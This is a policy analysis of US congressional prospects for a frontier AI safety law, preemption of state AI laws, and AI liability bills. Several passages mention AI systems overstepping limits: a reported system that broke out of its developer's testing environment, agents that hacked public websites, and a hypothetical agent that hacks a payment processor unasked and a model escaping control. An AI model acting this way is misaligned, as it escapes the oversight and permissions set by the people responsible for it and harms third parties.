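Shakeel Hashim has made the boldest forecast, writing on November 4 that he suspected Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to include tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models, and narrower limits on state laws. He also thought strict liability or data center moratoria might be possible.

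Hashim gave no probability, and his forecast combines several predictions. It would be wrong if Congress passed a strong bill in October, or passed one that required testing but not approval. He predicted that Congress would pass the bill but did not predict whether Trump would sign it.

His timetable looks too fast. Even a bill with very little opposition can take months, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did. The Senate passed it in December 2024, near the end of one Congress, and had to pass it again in February 2025. The House followed in April, and Trump signed it in May. The 2008 law on testing children's products took longer, from its introduction in the House in November 2007 to Bush's signature the following August. A frontier safety law would be more contentious than either, and three of the five proposals in the table still have no published bill text.

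Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter *Platformer*, doubts that Congress will act. He warns that lawmakers made similar promises about social media and did not keep them. The Kids Online Safety Act is one example. It would have required online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it.

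Some of the leading AI companies want a law, but Microsoft and Snap supported the Kids Online Safety Act, and that wasn't enough to pass it. Party control of the House is probably a more important difference between the two cases. Republican leaders controlled the House in 2024 and didn't bring the Kids Online Safety Act to a vote. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so a bill that passes the Senate should at least get a vote in the House.

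Arguments over detail could also slow a frontier safety law. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that definitions and scope have often been serious obstacles to AI legislation, even where lawmakers broadly agree on the goals. The proposals already differ on whether NIST, the Energy Department or private firms should test models. That choice affects which committees are in charge and which experts the government has to hire.

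A crisis could speed up passage of a frontier safety law. Solender points out that Congress's recent bursts of bipartisan lawmaking have tended to follow crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022. Those laws show that large bills can get 60 Senate votes, but they are weaker evidence that a president would sign a bill he opposes, because Joe Biden supported all three.

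Some Republicans are already responding to incidents. In July, Erin Houchin of Indiana cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment in explaining her support for the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites and told congressional leaders that industry-run tests were not enough. Incidents have also made catastrophic risk one of the few subjects on which AI bills gained ground in 2026. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted this trend in June and linked it to national security concerns.

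### Which version could get 60 votes and a signature?

**Transparency and incident reporting** would be the easiest duties to pass. The largest developers already publish safety frameworks, and California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws. A federal version would require little more of these companies, so Republicans could vote for it without much fear of slowing the companies down. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the FRONTIER Act by saying it covers only a handful of companies and spares startups (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The main risk is a dispute over whether the federal law would replace state laws. Companies would have little reason to lobby for a federal reporting duty if they still had to meet every state's duty.

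**Mandatory outside audits** also have a fair chance. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six House sponsors are Republicans, Maloy backs outside checks, and companies promised external audits in their September agreement with the White House. Even Cruz's independent judges would be a step toward such audits. In the Senate, Hawley, Jerry Moran, Young and Mike Rounds could provide the four Republican votes needed.

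The verifiers will be harder to get through Congress than the yearly auditors. Auditors would only check that a company kept its own promises, a role familiar from accounting. Verifiers would have much more power over a company because they could tell it that its promises aren't good enough. If negotiators need to weaken the bill, they could keep the audits and make the verifiers' conclusions advisory.

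An emergency power could be part of the same bill, since the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act both have Republican sponsors. Trump might like a clear legal power to stop a model but dislike the time limits and court review that come with it. Democrats would probably insist on those limits to keep him from using the power to punish companies he is angry with.

**Approval before release** faces the same distrust and has fewer supporters. Trump has ruled out mandatory licensing, yet ARI reports that his administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. He might accept an approval law that left the decision to him, but Democrats would trust that version least. If Congress took the decision away from him, he would probably veto the bill. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators, and Hawley is the only one who has come close to sponsoring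 such a law.

Compulsory testing without an approval requirement is a more plausible way to go beyond audits. Klobuchar, Cantwell, Hawley and Blumenthal all want government experts to test models. A law could require companies to submit their models for testing and let officials act only if they found an imminent danger. This would fall short of Hashim's forecast but be much stronger than today's voluntary reviews.

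Support from the companies may not be enough to persuade Trump to sign a bill. In a September post that Solender cites, he mocked AI leaders for requesting regulation he thought would bankrupt them. He could dismiss a joint request from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same way. He would find it harder to refuse a bill that Thune and most Senate Republicans had voted for.

The most likely law would therefore resemble the FRONTIER Act, with frameworks, incident reports, audits and a limited emergency power. It is more likely to pass in late 2027 or 2028 than in early 2027, unless a serious incident changes Republican votes sooner. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If the next version keeps that deadline and Trump signs it in December 2027, developers will have until December 2028, a month after the next presidential election.

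## When would Congress override state AI laws?

Congress will probably override state AI laws only in a bill that also imposes federal duties on developers, and that bill would probably override only state laws on the same subjects as those duties. Republicans have controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency since January 2025, and every attempt to override state AI laws since then has failed. Democrats have less reason to want preemption, but they may have to offer some to get Trump to sign a safety law.

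### The moratorium of 2025

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the House's 2025 reconciliation bill, with no federal rules to replace them. The House passed the bill in May by 215 to 214, so a single switched vote would have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no because of it.

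Ted Cruz's Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money, so a state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money. Seventeen Republican governors still asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. After Cruz's deal with Marsha Blackburn collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strike the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The moratorium failed even though it couldn't be filibustered and needed only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could have lost three of their votes and still kept it. At least five Republican senators had signed a letter against it or raised concerns.

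### The defense bill and the December order

House Republican leaders tried again that November to override state AI laws. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that by November 17 they were considering using the annual defense bill to do so. The circulating wording would have blocked states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trump supported the effort and said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

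Unlike a reconciliation bill, the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Republicans were again asking states to give up their laws without offering a federal safety standard in return. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defense bill wasn't the best place for the measure and that Republicans would look for another.

Trump then signed the executive order of December 11, 2025, which set up the Justice Department task force and the broadband condition. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and White House advisers to draft a law for Congress. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Federal law displaces state law when Congress passes a statute or when an agency uses power Congress has given it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has used this argument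 to contest each federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The advisers' proposal, released on March 20, 2026, urged Congress to adopt a federal rulebook but did not itself change any law, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains. Under the proposal, states would no longer be able to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", or penalize developers for other people's illegal use of their models. But states would keep general child-protection laws, including those against AI-generated sexual abuse material, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The White House had learned from the first defeat, as Blackburn had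 defended laws like these in 2025.

### The bills that offered something in return

Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Lori Trahan joined him after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, combined federal safety duties with three years of preemption.

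The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and part of a California law on marking AI-generated content. State attorneys general could still have enforced the new federal standards.

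Development and deployment are hard to separate. Suppose a state bans companion chatbots that encourage self-harm. The law appears to cover deployment, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

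Opposition came from both parties. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The sponsors never introduced the draft as a bill.

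The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced seven weeks later, had a narrower preemption clause but no expiry date. In the U.S. Congress text, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk:

- disclosing risks, safety practices and test results
- outside audits and verification
- reporting safety incidents

States could still protect minors, set rules for their own agencies, and regulate the people and businesses that use AI. They could also enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. The clause contained nothing about whistleblower protections, so state rules on them would probably survive.

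This was a much better offer to the states, but the details still favored developers. Preemption would have begun as soon as Trump signed the bill, while the federal framework requirement would have started a year later. California might therefore have had no framework requirement in force for up to a year. A court could interpret the word "new" to exempt laws already in force, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

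The clause also reached further than some of the federal duties, barring states from requiring audits even of companies exempt from federal audits because of their low revenue. The reception was mixed, as the title of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

Republican leaders controlled the schedule for floor votes, and the bill never got one. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

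### Why did preemption fail under Republican control?

The moratorium would have taken power from many Republican governors and state legislators. Senators need their support at home, and many of these officials had AI laws to defend. A Republican senator who voted for the moratorium would have sided with technology companies against officials in the senator's own party. Senators had little reason in the polls to do that, since Trump's voters also opposed federal limits on state AI laws.

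The 2025 proposals also would have broadly preempted state AI laws without adding federal protections. A senator who worried about chatbots and children could not tell voters that a federal law would protect them instead. In 2026 Obernolte and Trahan did offer federal protections, but the June draft's preemption was still too broad for most Democrats who had commented on it. Republicans who opposed any preemption had no reason to prefer a version that added federal regulation.

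Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws takes bipartisan compromise, even with the whole federal government involved. Jung works for TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, so the argument does not come from someone who wants preemption to fail. Past attempts are consistent with it. The one that needed no Democratic votes lost the support of almost every Republican, and the later ones never reached a vote.

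So party control mattered less than the terms on offer. A future Republican majority would face the same governors and still need Democratic votes for most bills.

### How would the rules differ for a company?

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report any serious safety incident within 24 hours, while federal law allows 72 hours and covers only catastrophic risks. At 9 a.m. on Monday, a company learns that it has lost control of one of its models and that its chatbot has encouraged a teenager to self-harm.

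| Type of federal law | Model escapes control | Chatbot encourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | Report to the state by Tuesday at 9 a.m. and to the federal government by Thursday at 9 a.m. | Report to the state by Tuesday at 9 a.m. |
| Federal ceiling on all AI incident reporting | Report to the federal government by Thursday at 9 a.m. | No report |
| Federal ceiling limited to catastrophic risk | Report to the federal government by Thursday at 9 a.m. | Report to the state by Tuesday at 9 a.m. |

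The broad ceiling has the most serious effect in the second case because it removes the state's rule without replacing it. The limited ceiling removes the state's rule only where a federal one exists.

If federal law set only a minimum standard, a company would have to file an extra report, though in practice it would probably send both on the same day. Courts would still strike down a state rule that made it impossible to obey federal law, such as a duty to publish details that federal law requires companies to keep secret. If Congress passed a safety law without addressing preemption, courts would have to determine how much state law it had meant to displace.

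The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set a limited ceiling on state AI laws. Developers would usually have 72 hours to report an incident, but only 24 hours to tell law enforcement about one that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the federal reports, so a state could still learn about an escaped model.

Existing state deadlines are no stricter than this. New York allows 72 hours, and California allows 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger. The dispute over incident reports is therefore mostly about what states may do later.

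### The case for one national rule

A company trains a model once and offers it in every state. If one state requires a change to the model itself, people in other states get the changed model too, although they had no vote on the law. On this view, Congress is the only legislature that represents everyone a frontier model affects. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks "don't stop at state lines", and that a bipartisan law would last through changes of government.

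The federal government also has knowledge that states lack, because it employs nuclear weapons experts, holds classified intelligence and negotiates with other countries. California can require a company to test whether its model helps design a weapon, but state officials may not be able to evaluate the results. Incident reports are more useful when they are collected in one place. If three companies have similar failures and each reports to a different state under different definitions, nobody may notice the pattern before the same failure happens at a fourth.

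Multiple state rules can make a company less safe even when each rule is sensible. In the first day after a model escapes, the engineers who understand the problem should be trying to contain it. If the company has to meet ten state deadlines and fill out ten forms, some of them will be talking to lawyers instead. This is harder on smaller developers, which have fewer people to spare.

These arguments are strongest for reports, audits and tests of catastrophic risk, and weaker for most other AI laws. Regulating how landlords use AI to screen tenants doesn't require nuclear expertise, and businesses already obey housing and employment laws that differ by state.

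### The case for state authority

Congress hasn't passed a frontier safety law, but federal lawmakers have learned from the states that have. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds for catastrophic risk are almost the same as California's, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had much less state experience to draw on.

AI also changes much faster than federal statutes do. A ceiling passed in 2027 would lock in a division of power based on what lawmakers understood then. If models became dangerous in an unexpected way in 2029, states could not respond in the preempted areas until Congress acted again, and the companies would need only 41 senators to block a new bill. Under a floor, a single state could respond within months. Its rule might be a mistake, but other states could see the results before copying it.

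Democrats also have reason to protect state power because a president who dislikes a federal safety law can appoint officials who rarely enforce it. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue, but only under the Commerce Department's rules.

Carson called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current floor on state laws into a ceiling. The objection is weaker against the July clause, which left most state AI laws alone. But the July clause would still stop state lawmakers from making frontier developers do more than Congress requires.

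On balance, the argument for one national system is convincing for incident reports and safety tests, but Congress wouldn't have to void state laws at the start to create one. California's frontier law already allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. If other states did the same, a company could file one report, and states would keep the power to demand more if the federal system failed.

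### How the midterms moved the bargain

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would let more protective state laws stand, and so would the SAFE AI Act outline. In 18 months, the leading proposals had gone from barring state rules, to setting limited federal ceilings, to setting something close to a federal floor.

The election probably influenced Trahan's change, though her critics had wanted it since June. Before November, a House bill needed Republican leaders to schedule it. From January, it will need the support of Hakeem Jeffries and the Democratic committee chairs, so Trahan has much less reason to defend a clause that many Democrats dislike.

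The exact wording will matter, because it isn't always easy to judge which rule is "more protective." A state might require a report within 24 hours but require less information than the federal form. Unless Congress specifies who decides, companies and states will probably ask the courts.

Letting states keep stricter laws makes the bill easier for Democrats to support and harder for Republicans, because they would have to accept federal regulation and would get very little preemption in return.

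### Would Democrats still accept some preemption?

Preemption helped stop a popular privacy bill in a Democratic House in 2022. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the national bill, which would have overridden most of California's privacy law, by 53 votes to 2 that July. Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker and a Californian, said it didn't guarantee the same protections as her state's law, and it never reached the floor. Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposed the bill because she thought its enforcement was too weak.

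Two years later Cantwell wrote a privacy bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, that did preempt most state privacy laws and also let people sue companies. That bill failed too, but it shows that Cantwell will accept preemption if she considers the other terms strong enough. She seems to take much the same position on AI, where she opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak.

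California's House members will again be hard to win over. Scott Wiener, who wrote the state's frontier safety law, is about to enter the House and may have to vote on whether to override it. Jeffries has votes to spare, but he would not want to lose most of the California delegation.

Some safety groups would also accept limits on state laws in exchange for federal rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists narrow, conditional preemption among its terms for a federal law. One sensible condition would be to keep state laws in force until the matching federal duties begin. Another would be to end preemption after a few years unless Congress renewed it, so that companies would have to negotiate again.

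The White House would probably ask for more. In its March framework, it proposed that states not be allowed to regulate AI development at all, so a floor would give Trump almost nothing he requested. A ceiling limited to catastrophic risk would give him part of what he requested, and he could present it as the single standard he demanded. He may also want protection for developers whose models other people misuse, which Democrats would find much harder to accept.

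Companies also have reasons to compromise. Under a federal floor, they would still have to follow state laws, but a developer might accept that, along with mandatory audits, in return for the FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders. Trade groups that want a single set of national rules would be less satisfied.

The most plausible bargain is therefore for Congress to set strong federal reporting and audit rules for catastrophic risk and bar states from going further in those two areas. States would keep their laws on children, consumers and the use of AI. This deal could pass in late 2027 or 2028 if Trump makes the limit on states a condition of signing a safety law. Another broad moratorium on state AI laws has almost no chance in this Congress, because Democrats control the floor in both chambers and no longer need Republican help to stop it.

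### New state laws can force a settlement

Congress made a similar bargain in 2016, under pressure from a Vermont law that required labels on genetically modified food. The House had voted in 2015 to stop states from requiring such labels, but the Senate version failed a cloture vote in March 2016, 48 to 49, well short of the 60 votes needed. Vermont's law took effect that July. The same month, the Republican-controlled Congress passed a compromise that overrode Vermont's law but created a national disclosure requirement, and President Barack Obama, a Democrat, signed it.

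Food companies settled because Vermont's law was expensive, forcing them to change their packaging or stop selling some products there. Today's frontier safety laws mostly require what large developers already do, so ten more copies of the California law would add paperwork without putting the same pressure on them. A strict law that differed from the existing ones, such as one requiring state approval before release, would make companies much more willing to make concessions in exchange for a national rule. It would also give safety advocates something valuable to defend, and they might then ask for more than companies would concede.

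The White House has tried to stop state AI laws before Congress would need to override them, including in Republican states. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google sales manager, proposed an AI Transparency Act in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent.

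On February 12 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia won the primary for a state Senate seat against the incumbent, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary easily, though it doesn't show that voters cared about his bill.

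Fiefia also signed the June letter against the Great American AI Act and leads a task force on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. They have tried to answer the complaint about a patchwork of state laws by getting states to coordinate their rules. If states do, companies lose one of their best arguments for preemption. Companies may also have less reason to bargain, because similar laws in 20 states are much easier to follow than 20 different ones.

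Pressure from Washington can have the same effect. Each time the White House persuades a state legislature to drop a bill, companies face one fewer state law and have less reason to accept federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws. The state sessions that begin in January 2027 will show whether the White House can still persuade legislatures after the Republican defeat.

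## What would it take to pass an AI liability law?

A bill that gives people a broad new right to sue AI developers could pass the House in 2027 on Democratic votes alone, but it would probably fall short of 60 votes in the Senate. A narrower bill, or one that also gives developers some protection from lawsuits, has a better chance. Until Congress acts, people harmed by AI mostly have to rely on state *tort law*, the largely judge-made rules on when someone who causes harm must pay for it.

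### One outage under four rules

Suppose a retailer asks an AI agent to speed up a late payment. Nobody tells the agent to hack anything, but it breaks into a payment processor's computers and disables them for two days. The processor loses $20 million and sues the company that developed the agent.

| Rule | What the processor must prove | How the developer could win |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless, and that caused the outage | Show that it took reasonable care |
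| Product liability | The agent was defective when released, and the defect caused the outage | Show that no safer design was practical |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the outage | Show that something else caused it |
| Safe harbor | Usually that the developer was reckless | Prove that it met the required standard |

Courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of this outage from 5% to 1%, it would prevent an average of $800,000 in losses a year. A developer that refused to spend $500,000 on it would probably be careless. If the safeguard cost $1 million, the developer could reasonably skip it, and the processor would bear the loss.

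The two rules also differ when the developer buys the safeguard. A 1% risk remains, which causes an average of $200,000 in harm a year. Under negligence, the developer pays for none of that harm because it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for all of it, which gives it a reason to charge more for the agent or release it to fewer customers. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk from AI agents.

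To win a negligence or product liability claim, the processor would also need training records and test results, which the developer controls, to show what went wrong. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute makes this argument for strict liability in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill for states. The bill covers only frontier developers and very large harms, such as 100 deaths, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A $20 million outage would qualify only if the payment system counted as critical infrastructure.

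Purely financial losses are also hard to recover. In most states, a business that loses sales because of a stranger's carelessness usually can't get compensation unless it also suffered an injury or property damage. The processor could argue that the agent damaged its systems, but shops that couldn't take payments for two days would have a much weaker case.

Contracts can limit damages too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Delta Air Lines, a customer, said it lost $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability at a few million dollars. In 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's lawsuit proceed.

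### What the federal bills would do

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley wrote the main bill to expand lawsuits. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would owe damages for such a defect even if it had taken "all possible care". The bill's term for this is strict liability, but it is narrower than the rule in the table because the claimant must still prove a defect.

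The bill would make some of that proof easier by letting a court infer a defect when the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Developers could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, and the retailer would also be liable if it had substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it.

The bill is less clear about whether the payment processor could sue. It counts financial injury as harm, which would help the processor, but the section on who may sue lists individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, but not businesses. Elsewhere the bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, so a court would have to decide the question.

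The AI LEAD Act would also become stronger if Congress passed a frontier safety law. If a developer broke a safety rule, its product would automatically count as defective for the risks that the rule covers. Following the rule would count in the developer's favor but would not block a lawsuit.

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, wrote a bill with the opposite aim. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would protect a developer from lawsuits over errors its AI makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the model, the instructions that shape its behavior, and its known limitations. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, or if it failed to update those documents within 30 days of finding a serious new flaw and the failure caused harm.

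Senator Lummis says the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" (Senator Lummis's office, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). The bill's text supports her. The bill would not protect the developer in the outage, because the retailer was not a licensed professional serving a client.

Two bills from October 2026 deal directly with AI agents. One is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Lori Trahan released in draft on October 7 and which would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The bill comes closest to strict liability of the federal proposals and would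 help the processor most.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act a week earlier. It would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to set reasonable limits. This standard is close to negligence, but the criminal penalties are much harsher than damages.

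| Bill | Committee | Who will lead it from January |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate Judiciary | A new chair, because Durbin is retiring |
| RISE Act | Senate Commerce | Probably Maria Cantwell |
| CLAIM Act | Not yet introduced; probably House Judiciary and House Energy and Commerce | Probably Jamie Raskin and Frank Pallone |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably Senate Judiciary, because it amends the federal hacking law | A new chair |

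The RISE Act has lost its best chance of reaching the floor, because Cantwell is unlikely to schedule a bill that protects developers and requires only disclosure from them. Lummis is also leaving the Senate. The AI LEAD Act loses Durbin as a sponsor, but Hawley can reintroduce it with another Democrat.

### Who wants more lawsuits, and who wants fewer?

Trial lawyers have an interest in new rights to sue, and the AI LEAD Act would let successful plaintiffs recover their legal fees. Parents' groups bring the most sympathetic cases. Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology, endorsed the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, citing families whose children had been harmed on social media and gaming platforms. Chris Van Hollen included developer liability in his AI plan while campaigning for majority leader.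 After the midterms, Reuters reported that Democrats were preparing bills on company liability and testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

Conservatives can support AI lawsuits without supporting a new federal agency, because parents can sue and juries can decide without any official having to approve a model. The AI LEAD Act draws partly on a model law from ALEC, a conservative network of state legislators, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. In 2026, Marsha Blackburn drafted a broad AI bill that would also end Section 230 protection for online platforms, according to PYMNTS. Her draft appears to be the bill that Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes as allowing negligence, strict liability and warranty claims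 against developers.

Developers and most business groups oppose an AI liability law, as do Republicans who have spent decades trying to limit lawsuits. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The AI LEAD Act covers nearly any software that makes predictions or decisions, so thousands of ordinary companies have a reason to fight it, whereas the FRONTIER Act applies to only a handful.

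The administration's position is less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that holding AI's creators liable was the surest way to make it safe, Stanciuc reports. But Bessent hasn't endorsed a liability bill, and he and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. The White House's March framework also sought to protect developers when other people use their models illegally.

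### Why the coalition falls short of 60 votes

Hawley and Democrats agree enough to produce bipartisan bills, but those bills attract few Republican votes. Roll Call noted in October that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party. According to PolicyRisk, the AI LEAD Act's other cosponsors include Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent who caucuses with the Democrats. The other Republicans who might vote for testing, such as Jerry Moran and Todd Young, have little reason to support private lawsuits.

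Democrats could also lose votes from their own senators. In 2005 more than a dozen Senate Democrats, many from rural or conservative states, voted to protect gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. Some of the new red-state Democrats could want similar protection for software companies. If three Democrats voted no and three Republicans voted yes, a bill would have 56 votes, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

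Developers are also less likely to cooperate on liability than on audits, because they can estimate the cost of a yearly audit but not what a jury will award after a major accident.

### What happens if Congress does nothing?

State tort law already applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia, whose son died after talking with a Character.AI chatbot, pursue a product liability claim against the company. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the case as a sign that courts are starting to see AI systems as products. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on whether the chatbot was a product.

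State legislatures can change liability rules themselves. Bills in Illinois, New York and other states would apply product liability to AI, while others would protect companies that follow a federal guide to managing AI risks, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

Existing law has gaps, especially for harm by AI agents. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when no person intended the attack. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet nobody would be legally responsible. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil proposes three changes to hold companies responsible for what their systems do. Carolina Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) also finds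 important gaps, particularly for developers.

Trial lawyers and AI developers can both tolerate deadlock, because lawyers can keep bringing cases in state courts and developers can keep contesting them one at a time. Neither side is under enough pressure to accept a bad deal, so a liability bill is less urgent than a safety law for most of the people who would negotiate it.

A federal safety law could still weaken state lawsuits by accident. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a man sued after a heart catheter burst during surgery. Federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" for approved medical devices. It did not mention lawsuits, but the Supreme Court held that a damages award counts as a requirement and blocked the claims.

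Most negligence claims would probably survive the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would leave general state laws in place. But the bill limits what states can require on audits, so it is harder to predict whether a claim that a developer was careless to skip an audit would survive. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the bill that preserves damages claims.

The liability bills are more explicit about state law. The AI LEAD Act would set minimum federal protections and let states give people stronger rights. The RISE Act would block state claims wherever its liability protection applied, except claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

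### Could limited liability buy mandatory audits?

Republicans have controlled both chambers of Congress since January 2025 but have not enacted a safe harbor for AI developers. They would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate, as they did for the 2005 law that shields gun makers from many lawsuits. From January they will also need Democratic committee chairs to take up the bill, so a liability shield that offers nothing in return has almost no chance of passing before 2029.

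A law that gives developers legal protection in exchange for safeguards is more plausible. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares three ways to handle harm from AI agents. The first is ordinary lawsuits. The second gives developers immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure, which should make them more open about problems. The third is no-fault compensation, which pays victims from a fund without a trial, as the United States has done for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. In 2025, former White House adviser Dean Ball proposed a version of the immunity approach, in which developers who chose to be certified by private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

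But an auditor can miss things. If the developer in the outage had passed its audit, full immunity would prevent the processor from recovering any damages, however serious the flaw. Congress could instead presume that an audited developer took reasonable care and let the processor try to prove otherwise. That would protect developers less, but Democrats would find it much easier to defend.

Congress has limited lawsuits over computer failures before. The Y2K Act of 1999 dealt with programs that might fail when the year changed to 2000. It gave companies up to 90 days to respond and fix a problem before most lawsuits could proceed, but it did not apply to claims for death or personal injury. The Senate passed it 81 to 18, and Bill Clinton, a Democrat, signed it. An AI bill could divide claims the same way, limiting what developers owe for business losses from an outage while still letting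 an injured child's family sue. Parents' groups would then have less reason to oppose the bill, though trial lawyers would still object.

### Is strict liability on the table?

The morning after the midterms, Shakeel Hashim wrote that strict liability for developers "may even be on the table". He is right if he means that Congress will consider it, since Trahan has a draft and Democratic chairs can give it a hearing.

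A strict liability law is very unlikely in 2027 or 2028 unless an AI agent causes a disaster whose victims existing law does not compensate. Trump would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. No Republican senator, including Hawley, has proposed strict liability for all harm. Even the AI LEAD Act, which requires proof of a defect, would struggle to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Van Hollen's plan mentions liability but does not commit him to strict liability.

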